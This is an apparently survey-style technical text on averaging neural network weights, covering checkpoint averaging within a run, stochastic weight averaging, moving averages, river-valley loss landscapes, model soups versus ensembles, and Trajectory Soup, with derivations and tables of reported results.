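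## Averaging the weights of one training run

Checkpoints from a single run are usually easy to average. Their hidden units are in the same order, and late checkpoints are close enough together that the line between them rarely crosses a loss barrier. The benefit of averaging depends on the curvature of the loss between them.

### The loss at the midpoint

Suppose the loss is a bowl with Hessian $H$ and its lowest point at $\theta^*$, and two checkpoints sit at $a = \theta^* + u$ and $b = \theta^* + v$. The midpoint lies above the bottom by $\tfrac18 (u+v)^\top H (u+v)$. The two checkpoints lie above it by an average of $\tfrac14 (u^\top H u + v^\top H v)$. The difference is $\tfrac18 (u-v)^\top H (u-v)$, and $u - v$ equals $a - b$, so

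$$L\Big(\frac{a+b}{2}\Big) = \frac{L(a) + L(b)}{2} - \frac18 (a-b)^\top H (a-b).$$

In the earlier bowl with curvatures 10 and 0.1, the checkpoints at $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, 3)$ each have a loss of 5.45, and their average has a loss of 0.45. The last term is $10 \cdot 2^2/8 = 5$, which accounts for the whole drop.

If the curvature between the checkpoints is zero, so is the last term. In a perfectly flat basin, averaging therefore neither raises nor lowers the loss.

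The formula compares the midpoint's loss with the mean of the two checkpoints' losses, not with the lower of the two. Two checkpoints with errors of 1 and 3 along a direction of curvature 10 have losses of 5 and 45. Their midpoint has a loss of 20, which is below the mean of 25 but far above 5. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* attributes the success of merging to checkpoints whose errors point in opposing directions. Along a single direction, the midpoint can beat both checkpoints only if their errors have opposite signs, but any difference along a curved direction is enough for it to beat the mean.

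### Averaging as a noise filter

Late in training, gradient noise largely determines how far apart the checkpoints are. Take one direction with curvature $\lambda$, and let $x$ be the distance from the bottom. If the gradient noise $\xi$ has variance $\sigma^2$, each SGD step gives

$$x_{k+1} = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,x_k - \eta\,\xi_k .$$

The variance $V$ of $x$ settles at the value that a further step leaves unchanged:

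$$V = (1-\eta\lambda)^2 V + \eta^2\sigma^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2\lambda - \eta\lambda^2}.$$

This holds as long as $\eta\lambda$ is below 2. The noise raises the loss by $\tfrac12\lambda V$ on average. *Extra-Merge* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same variance $V$ in its analysis of merged language models.

Averaging $N$ independent checkpoints would divide this excess by $N$. But checkpoints $s$ steps apart have a correlation of $r = (1-\eta\lambda)^s$, so the variance of their average is

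$$\frac{V}{N}\Big[1 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\Big(1 - \frac{j}{N}\Big) r^j\Big].$$

The table gives the results for $\eta = 0.1$, $\sigma = 1$ and ten checkpoints that are ten steps apart.

| | Curvature 10 | Curvature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the weight | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Correlation of neighbouring checkpoints | 0 | 0.90 |
| Excess loss of one checkpoint | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Excess loss of the average | 0.005 | 0.0185 |

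Averaging the ten checkpoints removes 90% of the excess loss along the sharp direction but only about 26% along the flat one. The weights bounce quickly across sharp directions, so their errors cancel within a few checkpoints. They drift slowly along flat directions, so the checkpoints have nearly the same error there and averaging cancels little of it.

Spacing the checkpoints 230 steps apart would reduce the excess loss along the flat direction to about 0.003. But the window would then cover more than 2,000 steps, and the older checkpoints have had less training. Even at ten steps apart, the checkpoints are 45 steps old on average. If the loss also has a constant slope of 0.1 along some third direction, each step lowers it by 0.001, so a lag of 45 steps adds 0.045 to the loss, which cancels the whole gain along the sharp direction.

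*Terminal Shrinkage Averaging Reveals a Schedule-Estimator Interaction in LLM Pretraining* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) derives the exact trade-off between lag and noise for a quadratic loss and tests it on small language models whose learning rate had decayed to 5% of its peak. A uniform average of recent checkpoints was worse than the last checkpoint by 0.0007 bits per byte of text, while a mixture of 40% average and 60% last checkpoint was better by 0.0008. These differences are tiny, but they appeared consistently across five runs.

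### Stochastic weight averaging and moving averages

Averaging the parameters that a noisy optimiser reaches at each step is older than deep learning. Lakshmanan traces it to work by Polyak and Ruppert, who averaged over all the steps of a run. For suitable problems with a single minimum, the variance of this average approaches the lowest possible value as the number of steps grows.

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, adapted the idea to neural networks as stochastic weight averaging (SWA). They first train a network as usual, typically for about 75% of the normal number of epochs (passes over the data). They then continue with a fairly high constant learning rate and save the weights after every epoch. Or they repeatedly lower the learning rate from high to low and save the weights at each low point. The final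 network is the plain mean of the saved weights. If the network uses batch normalisation, its stored statistics then need recomputing.

The high learning rate keeps the checkpoints far enough apart for their errors to cancel. Izmailov and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs without lowering the learning rate. The individual checkpoints had an accuracy of about 65%, while averaging their weights from epoch 140 onwards gave 81.7%. Conventional training of the same architecture, for 200 epochs with a decaying learning rate, gave 80.8%, so the gain over conventional training was much smaller than the gain over individual checkpoints. With the same number of epochs as conventional training, SWA raised the accuracy of a 164-layer ResNet from 78.5% to 79.8%. On ImageNet, ten extra epochs of SWA raised the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet from 76.2% to 77.0%.

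An exponential moving average updates a running mean during training:

$$\bar\theta_k = \beta\,\bar\theta_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta_k .$$

In an exponential moving average of the weights, a checkpoint $j$ steps old has coefficient $(1-\beta)\beta^j$. With $\beta = 0.999$, the average age is about 1,000 steps. Izmailov and colleagues found that a moving average of the weights from a run with a decaying learning rate did about as well as the run's final weights.

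Latest-weight averaging takes the plain mean of the $k$ most recent checkpoints. *Stop Wasting My Time!* (2022) introduced it as a way to get a good network sooner, and reports saving up to 68 GPU hours for a ResNet on ImageNet. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (Ajroldi, Orvieto and Geiping, 2025) tested this method and moving averages on seven tasks, including translation, speech recognition and medical imaging. Either method cut the computation needed to reach a target score by about 15%. A window of about 1% of the training run worked well on all the tasks. When training ran to the end of its schedule, averaging improved the final scores only slightly.

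### The claim of wider optima

Izmailov and colleagues argue that SGD stops near the edge of a wide, flat region of good weights, and that averaging moves the network towards the centre. They measured training loss and test error along ten random directions from each solution, and both rose more slowly around the SWA solution. On the line through the two solutions, the SGD solution was next to a steep rise, while the SWA solution was well inside the flat region. There was no barrier between them, so they were different points in the same basin.

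The SWA network had a slightly higher training loss than the SGD network but a test error about 1.5 percentage points lower. Izmailov and colleagues explain this with the shifted-loss argument, since a shift increases the loss less at a central point than next to a steep rise.

The comparison measures sharpness only along random directions. The SGD network also ended with a low learning rate, while the SWA checkpoints came from a high one. A high learning rate could favour wider regions even without averaging.

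### Where averaging and SAM end up

*When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022) compared SWA with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). On an image task and a code-summarisation task, the SWA solution was again in the same basin as the solution from ordinary training. The SAM solution was in a different basin, separated from the ordinary one by a high loss barrier, although both runs started from the same weights. SAM's final weights were also close to a steep rise in loss in one direction, much like the final weights of ordinary training. Averaging several checkpoints of a SAM run moved the network away from the steep side.

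They then ran the methods on 42 combinations of task and network. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for a few of them.

| Network and task | Ordinary training | SWA | SAM | SAM with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 80.9 | +1.6 | +1.8 | +2.2 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 92.8 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| RoBERTa, textual entailment | 87.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
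| T5-based model, trivia questions | 67.7 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Graph network, properties of molecules | 25.7 | +1.9 | −0.1 | +1.3 |

SWA beat ordinary training in 10 of the 12 experiments on graphs, and SAM did so in only 4. On language tasks, SAM was the best or joint best method in 7 of 10 experiments, while SWA made a clear difference in only 1 and lowered the score in 4. SWA also did little for vision transformers.

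These results don't show that averaging fails on transformers in general. Kaddour and colleagues averaged checkpoints from the ordinary run, without switching to a high learning rate for the last part of training, and their language experiments were fine-tuning runs. Both choices may have left little noise for averaging to cancel. Averaging is more likely to help when a transformer is pretrained at a high learning rate.

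Neither method improved one graph network that predicts protein functions, and SWA made it noticeably worse. The network's weights with the lowest training loss were far from those with the lowest test loss, so moving towards the centre of the training basin did not help.

### The river valley

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, propose a picture of pretraining that explains when averaging works. The loss landscape is a deep valley with steep sides and a river that slopes gently along the bottom. Formally, the river is a curve on which the gradient points along the flattest direction of the Hessian. The simplest example is

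$$L(x, y) = \tfrac12 \gamma x^2 - y ,$$

where the river is the line $x = 0$ and the loss falls as $y$ grows.

The loss of a checkpoint is then the height of the river at the nearest point plus the height of the checkpoint above the river. A high learning rate moves the weights faster along the river but also pushes them higher up the sides. While the learning rate stays constant, this noise therefore hides most of the progress. Lowering the learning rate lets the weights settle towards the river, and the loss drops sharply.

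Averaging also brings the weights closer to the river, because checkpoints on opposite sides of the valley have opposite errors, which cancel. For small $\eta\lambda$, the excess loss $\tfrac12\lambda V$ is about $\eta\sigma^2/4$. Dividing the learning rate by ten therefore removes about 90% of this excess once the weights have settled. Averaging ten independent checkpoints also removes about 90%.

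Wen and colleagues tested the valley picture on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. They trained it at a constant learning rate and measured the loss on the line between the checkpoints at 20 and 25 billion tokens. The loss dipped in the middle, as expected if the two checkpoints were on opposite sides of a valley. They also trained a second branch from the 20-billion-token checkpoint with a decaying learning rate. The loss fell steadily on the line from that checkpoint to the end of the branch, so the branch's last checkpoint had a lower loss than any average of the two.

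They attribute the steep sides to words that are inherently hard to predict. In a toy language of cities and the names of their residents, the total curvature for a city is $1 - \sum_j P_j^2$, scaled by how often the city appears, where $P_j$ is the share of residents with name $j$. Before scaling, this is 0 if all residents have the same name and 0.5 if they are split evenly between two names. Cities with predictable names form the river, and those with varied names form the sides. In this toy language, the model mostly learns the predictable names at a high learning rate, then refines the probabilities of the others as the rate decays. If real language works the same way, averaging mostly improves predictions where several words are plausible, and adds few new facts.

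If the river bends, including weights from too far back in the run can raise the loss of the average. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (Lu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses the example $L = (y - \sin x)^2 - \alpha x$, in which the river follows a sine curve when $\alpha$ is small. The points $(0, 0)$, $(\pi/2, 1)$ and $(\pi, 0)$ all lie on the curve, but their average, $(\pi/2, 1/3)$, is on the side of the valley, and its loss is 0.44 higher than their average loss. The identity for the bowl doesn't apply because the Hessian changes along the river.

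### Averaging in place of learning-rate decay

The link between averaging and decay can also be derived directly. Let a run start at $\theta_0$ and take steps $s_1, \dots, s_N$, so that $\theta_j = \theta_0 + s_1 + \dots + s_j$. The average of $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ is

$$\bar\theta = \theta_0 + s_1 + \frac{N-1}{N}\,s_2 + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\,s_N .$$

The average is thus where the run would have ended if the same steps had shrunk linearly towards zero. Weighting the checkpoints unequally corresponds to other decay schedules, and *WSM* (2025) gives a method for converting a schedule into these weights. The match is only approximate, because a run whose learning rate decays computes its later gradients at points less affected by noise.

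The link also suggests that a run whose checkpoints will be averaged should keep a higher learning rate. In the simplest case, averaging the last two points halves the final step, so the best final step is twice as long as it would be without averaging. In Ousherovitch and Wang's experiments, raising the final learning rate from 5% to 15% of its peak made the last checkpoint worse by 0.0038 bits per byte but improved the mixture of the last checkpoint and the average.

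Researchers disagree about whether averaging can fully replace decay. Ajroldi and colleagues found that averaging without decay gave worse results than decay on every task except medical imaging, where scores varied a lot between runs. Using both worked best. None of their tasks was language-model pretraining, where averaging has done better. *Anytime Pretraining* (2026) reports that averaging with a constant or slowly falling learning rate gave models with 150 and 300 million weights a final loss comparable to that of a well-tuned decay schedule. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes a 3-billion-weight flow model, which generates text by gradually transforming noise. The model was trained without any decay, and a moving average of its weights lowered the held-out loss from 1.006 to 0.968.

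ByteDance's experiments in *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* are the most extensive on this question, with models of up to 200 billion weights. ByteDance took a 13-billion-weight model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and started two further runs of 250 billion tokens, one with a constant learning rate and one with a decaying rate. Early on, averages of the constant-rate checkpoints scored well above both runs. By the end, they scored about the same as the decayed model. In other constant-rate runs, averaging raised the score on a test of writing short programs from 31.1 to 36.6 for a 13-billion-weight model, and from 54.3 to 61.6 for a 100-billion-weight model.

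Including old checkpoints can also make an average worse. After 204 billion tokens, averages of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored worse than the latest checkpoint, and averages that gave more weight to recent checkpoints did best. Later in training, the spacing and weighting mattered much less. The best spacing was about 8 billion tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80 billion for the 100-billion-parameter model.

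Averaging is also useful during training. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes using merged checkpoints to estimate how good a model would be after learning-rate decay, without a separate decay run for each estimate. When a small model's training collapsed, ByteDance restarted it from the average of three earlier checkpoints, and it trained stably again. But starting the next stage of training from an average rather than the latest checkpoint made little difference to the final scores.

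### Progress along one axis

Zhou and colleagues studied the path that averages follow during pretraining. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 124 million to 2 billion weights, and averaged eight checkpoints at a time, taken 500 steps apart. For the small GPT-2 model, the loss dipped in the middle of the line between neighbouring checkpoints but fell steadily along the line between neighbouring averages, as one would expect if the averages lie on the river.

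The averages also lay almost on a straight line. Zhou and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the axes along which a set of points varies most, to five consecutive averages. The first axis accounted for more than 94% of the variance, whereas the variance of the raw checkpoints was spread over several axes.

The 94% is weaker evidence of a river than it seems, because neighbouring averages share seven of their eight checkpoints. If the checkpoints followed a pure random walk in very many dimensions, five of them would have about 65% of their variance on one axis, and five overlapping averages would have about 96%. Zhou and colleagues argue that smoothing can't create a dominant axis from a random walk with no preferred direction. That is true of the average over many walks, but not of five neighbouring points on a single walk.

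The loss provides better evidence. *Extra-Merge* extends the line through the last four averages beyond the newest one for as long as the validation loss keeps falling. This gave a lower loss than plain averaging for all the GPT-2 and LLaMA models, and the advantage remained when the learning rate decayed and the gain from plain averaging faded. A random walk wouldn't lead to lower loss so consistently. For Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion weights, the mean score on four benchmarks was 56.9% for the last checkpoint, 57.1% for the plain average and 57.5% for the extended average. But the search used the same mean score to choose how far to extend the line, so some of the gain over the plain average may come from selection.

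### Flatter, lower or both

Averaged weights usually have a lower loss than the checkpoints that go into the average, provided that those checkpoints still differ because of noise. The evidence that averaging also finds flatter regions is mixed. Kaddour and colleagues measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue on each training batch and took the median.

| Network and task | Ordinary training | SWA | SAM | SAM with averaging |
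|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| Graph network, code summaries | 16.65 | 16.79 | 11.31 | 9.96 |

SWA cut the image network's curvature by more than half but did not change the graph network's. Yet it improved code summary scores by 0.7 to 0.8 points on both graph networks tested. Averaging can therefore improve a network without reducing its curvature, as in the example of the bowl with two weights.

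*Train Flat, Then Compress* (2022) reports that both SWA and SAM gave much flatter solutions than ordinary fine-tuning of BERT. *SWAD* (2021) reports that SWA finds flatter solutions than SAM, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite.

Some measures of sharpness can also make an average look flatter when the curvature hasn't changed. For example, if a checkpoint is 0.1 from the bottom of a bowl with curvature 10, a step of 0.05 in the worst direction raises its loss by 0.0625, mostly because of the slope. From the bottom, the same step raises the loss by 0.0125. By worst-direction sharpness, an average that reaches the bottom is therefore five times flatter than the checkpoint, even though the curvature is the same at both points.

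The learning rate may explain part of the remaining difference. In one analysis in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), sharpness stayed roughly constant while the learning rate was constant and rose when the rate decayed. But in a short experiment with a 3-billion-weight model, sharpness developed similarly with and without decay over 2,000 steps. If decay does increase sharpness, an average of constant-rate checkpoints could be flatter than a decayed model of equal loss simply because its learning rate never fell. ByteDance's two runs from the same checkpoint would be a good test, but the published results include only benchmark scores, not curvature.

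## Averaging separately trained models, or their predictions

Checkpoints from one training run share any error that affected the whole run, such as one caused by an unlucky data order. Networks from separate runs make more varied errors, so averaging across them can remove more. But separately trained networks may lie in different basins, in which case averaging their weights produces a network that performs poorly. Averaging their predictions avoids this problem but requires a forward pass through each network.

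### Model soups

To fine-tune a pretrained model, people usually try many combinations of settings, keep the network with the highest validation accuracy and discard the rest. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead averaged the weights of these networks. All the networks start from the same pretrained weights, so they often share a basin.

A uniform soup is the plain average of all the networks. A greedy soup includes only networks that help:

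1. Sort the networks by accuracy on a held-out validation set.
2. Start with the best one.
3. Try adding each of the others in turn, and keep it if the validation accuracy of the average doesn't fall.

On the validation set, a greedy soup therefore can't be worse than the best single network.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times, randomly choosing the learning rate, weight decay, training length and augmentation each time. The greedy soup included five of the 72 networks.

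| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.4% | 1 |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 1 |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 1 |
| Soup with learned proportions for each layer | 81.4% | 1 |
| Ensemble | 81.2% | One per network |
| Greedy ensemble | 81.9% | One per network |

The uniform soup was slightly worse than the best network because some of the 72 runs had gone badly. This problem was much worse on text. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned five language models on four classification tasks, 32 times each, with learning rates that varied by a factor of up to a thousand. The uniform soup never beat the best single network. For the largest model, the uniform soup's accuracy on textual entailment was 50.2%, compared with 82.7% for the best network and 84.8% for the greedy soup. The greedy soup improved on the best network in 10 of the 20 combinations of model and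 task.

For the best-known result, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer 58 times. A greedy soup of 14 of these networks reached 90.94% accuracy on ImageNet, against 90.72% for the network with the highest validation accuracy. This was a record in early 2022, just above the previous 90.88%. The record is now mainly of historical interest, but the comparison between the soup and the networks it averages still matters.

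The gain from averaging two networks was larger when their paths from the pretrained weights were closer to perpendicular. The midpoint identity for a bowl may explain this, since the gain in a bowl is proportional to the curvature times the squared distance between the networks. Two networks that have each moved a distance $r$ are $r$ apart if the angle between their paths is 60 degrees and $1.41r$ apart if it is 90 degrees. If the curvature is the same, the perpendicular pair gains twice as much.

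### When a soup matches an ensemble

An ensemble usually has a lower error than its members. A soup, which is a single network made by averaging the members' weights, would provide this benefit while running only one network if its loss were nearly the same as the ensemble's. Wortsman and colleagues derive an approximation for the difference between the two losses.

Let $f(\alpha)$ be the class scores for one input at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from one network to the other. The soup's scores are $f(\alpha)$, and the ensemble's are $(1-\alpha)f(0) + \alpha f(1)$. If the scores are roughly quadratic along the line, then

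$$(1-\alpha)f(0) + \alpha f(1) - f(\alpha) \approx c\,f''(\alpha), \qquad c = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}.$$

So the soup and the ensemble are identical if the scores change linearly between the two networks. To first order, the loss of the soup minus the loss of the ensemble is $-c\,g^\top f''$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores. The chain rule relates this product to the curvature of the loss $\ell$ along the line:

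$$\ell'' = \operatorname{Var}_{Y\sim p}[f'_Y] + g^\top f''.$$

Here $p$ is the soup's predicted probabilities, and the variance is over a class $Y$ drawn from them. The last step replaces the slope $f'$ by the difference between the two networks' scores, $\Delta f = f(1) - f(0)$, and averages over inputs $x$:

$$L_{\text{soup}} - L_{\text{ens}} \approx c\,\Big(-L'' + \mathbb{E}_x \operatorname{Var}_{Y\sim p}\big[\Delta f_Y(x)\big]\Big).$$

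The curvature term favours the soup when the loss is convex along the line. The variance term always favours the ensemble, but it is small when the two networks give similar scores or when the soup is confident. With two classes, the variance is $p(1-p)$ times the squared difference between the networks' margins, where $p$ is the soup's probability for the right class and a margin is the score of the right class minus that of the wrong one. If the margins differ by 2, the variance term at the midpoint favours the ensemble by 0.125 when $p$ is 0.5, but by only 0.005 when $p$ is 0.99.

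The two terms can cancel. If one network has a margin of 1, the other a margin of 3 and the midpoint a margin of 2, the curvature and the variance are both 0.42. The soup and the ensemble then have exactly the same loss, 0.127, which is well below the networks' average loss of 0.181. If instead both networks have a margin of 2 and the midpoint has a margin of 2.2, the variance is zero and the soup has a lower loss than the ensemble, 0.105 against 0.127. The formula predicts a difference of 0.020, close to the actual 0.022.

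In this analysis, convexity of the loss between the networks can make the soup better than the ensemble, while flatness and confidence together make it behave like the ensemble. On a perfectly flat line, the curvature term vanishes and the remaining term can only favour the ensemble. The analysis therefore doesn't support the idea that soups work because the loss between the networks is flat.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the approximation on 21 pairs of CLIP networks. It correlated strongly with the actual difference, and usually had the right sign, for learning rates up to 0.00001. They had to rescale the soup's scores first so that its confidence matched its accuracy. They excluded networks trained at a learning rate of 0.0001, which had moved so far from the pretrained weights that the approximation wasn't expected to be accurate.

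The learning rate also determined which method did better. At low rates, soups and ensembles had similar but mediocre accuracy, and at moderate rates both did well. At high rates, ensembles beat soups, though both did worse than at moderate rates. Ensembles were slightly more accurate overall on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but soups did better on shifted test sets, which are discussed under robustness to distribution shift. In *Rethinking Weight-Averaged Model-merging*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on convolutional networks and vision transformers. They concluded that averaging outputs or internal features is generally more expressive than averaging weights but takes more computation to run.

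Wortsman and colleagues also found that an ensemble of 20 networks differing only in random seed improved calibration, while a soup of the same networks did not have the same effect. A soup can therefore match an ensemble's accuracy but give less reliable estimates of its own uncertainty.

### Why ensembles can cross basins

A prediction ensemble evaluates each network only at its own weights, so the loss at weights between them doesn't affect it. In the earlier example with swapped hidden units, the network with averaged weights outputs zero, but the ensemble still computes $x$.

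The usual classification loss is convex in the predictions, though not in the weights, so the loss of an ensemble never exceeds the average loss of its members. Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2. Their average loss is 0.86, but the averaged probability of 0.55 has a loss of 0.60. The first network alone has a loss of 0.11, so on a single input an ensemble can still be worse than its best member.

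The benefit of combining models' predictions depends on the models making different errors. If three classifiers are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 10.4% of the time, compared with 20% if they always make the same errors.

*Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) measured disagreement between convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet by counting the test images on which two networks predicted different classes. Checkpoints from one training run made similar predictions. Networks trained from different random initial weights disagreed much more, and their weight vectors were almost perpendicular.

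Weak networks can disagree just because they make many random errors, so Fort and colleagues compared disagreement at a given accuracy. For a task with $C$ classes, two networks with accuracies $a$ and $b$ and independent errors would disagree on a fraction

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a) + (1-a)(1-b)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

of the images. With ten classes and two networks that are 90% accurate, this is 18.9%. Real networks from separate runs disagreed less than this, so their errors were partly shared. But they still offered a better combination of accuracy and disagreement than networks sampled around a single solution. Fort and colleagues tried four ways of sampling such networks, including random directions and Gaussian noise fitted to recent checkpoints. The sampled networks either agreed with the original or lost too much accuracy.

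They also tested CIFAR-10-trained networks on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how far the members' predicted probabilities were from the ensemble's average. The divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, 0.153 for networks from one run, and below 0.09 for the Gaussian samples.

Two solutions can be connected by a low-loss path and still make different predictions. Fort and colleagues built a curved path between two separately trained networks and found that accuracy stayed nearly constant along it while the predictions changed. This agrees with what Garipov and colleagues had found on their paths. According to *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024), the success of ensembles trained from different random weights is commonly explained by their access to such different solutions.

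Weight averaging and ensembling can also work together. Fort and colleagues averaged the weights of the last few checkpoints within each run, then combined the runs' predictions, and both steps improved the results. Weight averaging gave a better point within each basin, and ensembling combined predictions from several basins.

### Close enough to average, different enough to gain

Weight averaging therefore helps only when the networks are different enough to make different errors but similar enough to lie in the same basin, because the average of networks in separate basins fails.

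Averaging the weights of language models can fail when the models differ too much. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), soups of independently pretrained models scored close to random on downstream benchmarks. In continued pretraining, where the models presumably shared a basin, soups slightly outperformed ensembles.

Ghyselincks, Mackenzie and Shelhamer (2026), in *When is Model Souping Tasty?*, varied the similarity directly. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. From each of 26 checkpoints in that run, they trained four networks to convergence with different optimiser settings. They averaged the resulting 104 networks in all 5,356 possible pairs.

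More shared training made a soup more likely to succeed, but too much left little to gain from averaging. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one network's predicted probabilities are from another's, showed the same pattern. Pairs with a high divergence averaged badly, pairs with a very low one gained little, and the best soups came from pairs in between.

Ghyselincks and colleagues also tested whether compatibility is transitive, meaning that $B$ averages well with $C$ whenever $A$ averages well with both. $B$ usually did, so they call souping moderately transitive. This supports the idea of a shared low-loss region, although some triples were exceptions, like the three networks in the earlier example with loss $x^2y^2$.

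Averaging models that make different predictions doesn't guarantee a gain in accuracy. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) reports on four runs of one recipe that differed in their random seed. Two runs disagreed on 9.5% of test decisions. Averaging the weights of two runs produced a network 0.4 percentage points more accurate than its members, but the confidence interval ran from −0.2 to 0.9, so the experiment doesn't establish a gain. The averaged network differed from each member on 5.2% of decisions, close to the 4.75% that would result if its answer had always matched one of the two. It therefore gave an answer that neither member gave on at most about 1% of decisions.

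### Noise during training

Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, asked which training settings produce networks that average well. They use a version of the noise scale that includes momentum, which adds a share $\mu$ of the previous update to each new one:

$$\tilde S = \frac{\eta}{B(1-\mu)}.$$

A higher learning rate $\eta$, a smaller batch size $B$ or a higher momentum $\mu$ raises the ratio $\eta / (B(1-\mu))$. With $B = 128$ and $\mu = 0.9$, the ratio is about 0.0008 at a learning rate of 0.01 and about 0.016 at 0.2.

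In most of the experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a network at a constant learning rate and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint, they trained two copies separately while decaying the learning rate, then averaged them. The gain is the test accuracy of the averaged network minus that of a single one.

For an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, higher learning rates reduced the gain with batches of 16 but increased it with batches of 128 or 256. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the gain against the noise scale rather than the learning rate, the curves lined up, rising to a point and then falling.

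At a batch size of 128, averaging gave a median gain of 1.2 percentage points for networks trained at a learning rate of 0.2, compared with 0.2 points for those trained at 0.01. Single networks trained at the two rates had similar accuracy, about 75%, so networks that perform about equally well on their own can differ in how much they gain from averaging.

Other sources of noise had similar effects. Reducing the batch size from 256 to 16 raised the median gain from almost nothing to about 1 point, and raising the momentum to 0.9 increased it from about 0.2 to 1.0 points. Stronger weight decay also helped, but only in networks with normalisation layers. In these networks, smaller weights make each update larger relative to the weights, so weight decay acts like a higher learning rate.

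The gain may rise partly because a higher learning rate moves the two copies further apart before they settle. The features in the networks' last hidden layer became less similar as the gain rose, which fits this explanation. If the noise is too strong, training becomes unstable or the copies end up too far apart.

The results don't fit the simple idea that flatter networks average better. Zhang and colleagues computed the eight largest Hessian eigenvalues and found that networks trained at higher learning rates were in sharper minima but gained more from averaging. Plots of the loss between the networks showed broad, flat regions at both low and high noise, where averaging helped little. At intermediate noise, the loss dipped between the two networks, as it must for their average to outperform both.

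The learning rate with the largest gain from merging doesn't always produce the best merged network. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP network on satellite images, the gain rose almost linearly with the learning rate (a correlation of 0.98) and was four times as large at 0.0001 as at 0.000001. But the single networks trained at 0.0001 were the worst, and the moderate rate of 0.00003 produced the best merged network.

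Averaging within a single run may also provide much of the same gain. When Zhang and colleagues first applied stochastic weight averaging to each copy, merging the two copies helped less, and the final accuracy was about the same. The experiments used fairly small models and did not measure how the merged networks respond to noise in their weights.

### Trajectory Soup

In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) average language-model checkpoints both within and across training runs. The runs start from one pretrained checkpoint and differ in data order, learning rate, batch size, schedule or optimiser. They keep only runs whose training loss stays within 1% of the baseline's. They first average the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss within each run, then average the results across runs.

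Their analysis assumes a quadratic loss around a minimum $\theta^*$. For any random model $\theta$ with mean $\bar\theta$, the expected excess loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta)] - L(\theta^*) = \tfrac12(\bar\theta - \theta^*)^\top H(\bar\theta - \theta^*) + \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}\big(H\operatorname{Cov}(\theta)\big).$$

The first term is the bias $B$, which measures how far the runs are from the minimum on average. The covariance splits into two parts. The within-run variance $V_w$ comes from checkpoints that fluctuate around the centre of their own run. The between-run variance $V_b$ comes from differences between those centres, caused, for example, by different data orders.

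Averaging $K$ checkpoints within a run divides $V_w$ by an effective number $K_{\text{eff}}$, which is normally smaller than $K$ because the checkpoints are correlated. This averaging can't reduce $V_b$, since all the checkpoints share the same centre. Averaging across $N$ independent runs divides both variances by $N$. The last column gives an example with $B = 0.01$, $V_w = 0.04$, $V_b = 0.02$, $K_{\text{eff}} = 8$ and $N = 2$.

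| Method | Excess loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | $B + V_w + V_b$ | 0.070 |
| Average within one run | $B + V_w/K_{\text{eff}} + V_b$ | 0.035 |
| Average of one checkpoint per run | $B + V_w/N + V_b/N$ | 0.040 |
| Average within and across runs | $B + V_w/(N K_{\text{eff}}) + V_b/N$ | 0.0225 |

In this example, averaging more checkpoints from a single run can't bring the excess loss below 0.03. Adding more runs can bring it down towards 0.01, but averaging can't remove an error that all the runs share. The bias is fixed in the table, but in practice it changes with the choice of older or worse checkpoints, or when a fixed budget is divided into shorter runs.

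Huang and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 7.9 billion weights, of which 1.3 billion are active for each token. They trained it on up to 600 billion tokens of high-quality data, by which point further training barely helped. The table shows average benchmark scores before and after the same supervised fine-tuning.

| Method and budget | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
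|---|---|---|
| Average within one run | 68.55 | 61.11 |
| Final checkpoints of several runs, same total tokens | 68.43 | 61.05 |
| Trajectory Soup, same total tokens | 68.72 | 61.39 |
| Final checkpoints of several runs, full length | 68.67 | 61.23 |
| Trajectory Soup, full length | 68.96 | 61.52 |

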